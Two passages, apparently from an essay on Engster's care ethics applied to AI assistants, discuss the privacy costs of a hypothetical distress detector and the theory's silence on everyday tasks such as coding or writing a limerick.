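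The minimum standard does some harm to privacy. The imagined detector read the messages of 100 million people to find 142,500, and a regulator who cared only about the three aims would want it to read more, including old conversations and perhaps the user's location. Engster's virtue of respect and his 2004 list of civil liberties could restrain this, but neither is part of the three aims. A minimum that requires companies to look for distress therefore needs a separate rule about what they may keep and whom they may tell.

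The largest and least troubling omission in Engster's theory is everyday tasks such as coding, writing and analysis. As Askell and colleagues point out, these make up the vast majority of Claude's interactions. If someone wants a limerick for a colleague's leaving party, no basic need is at stake, and the theory gives no guidance on whether the limerick should be kind or funny.
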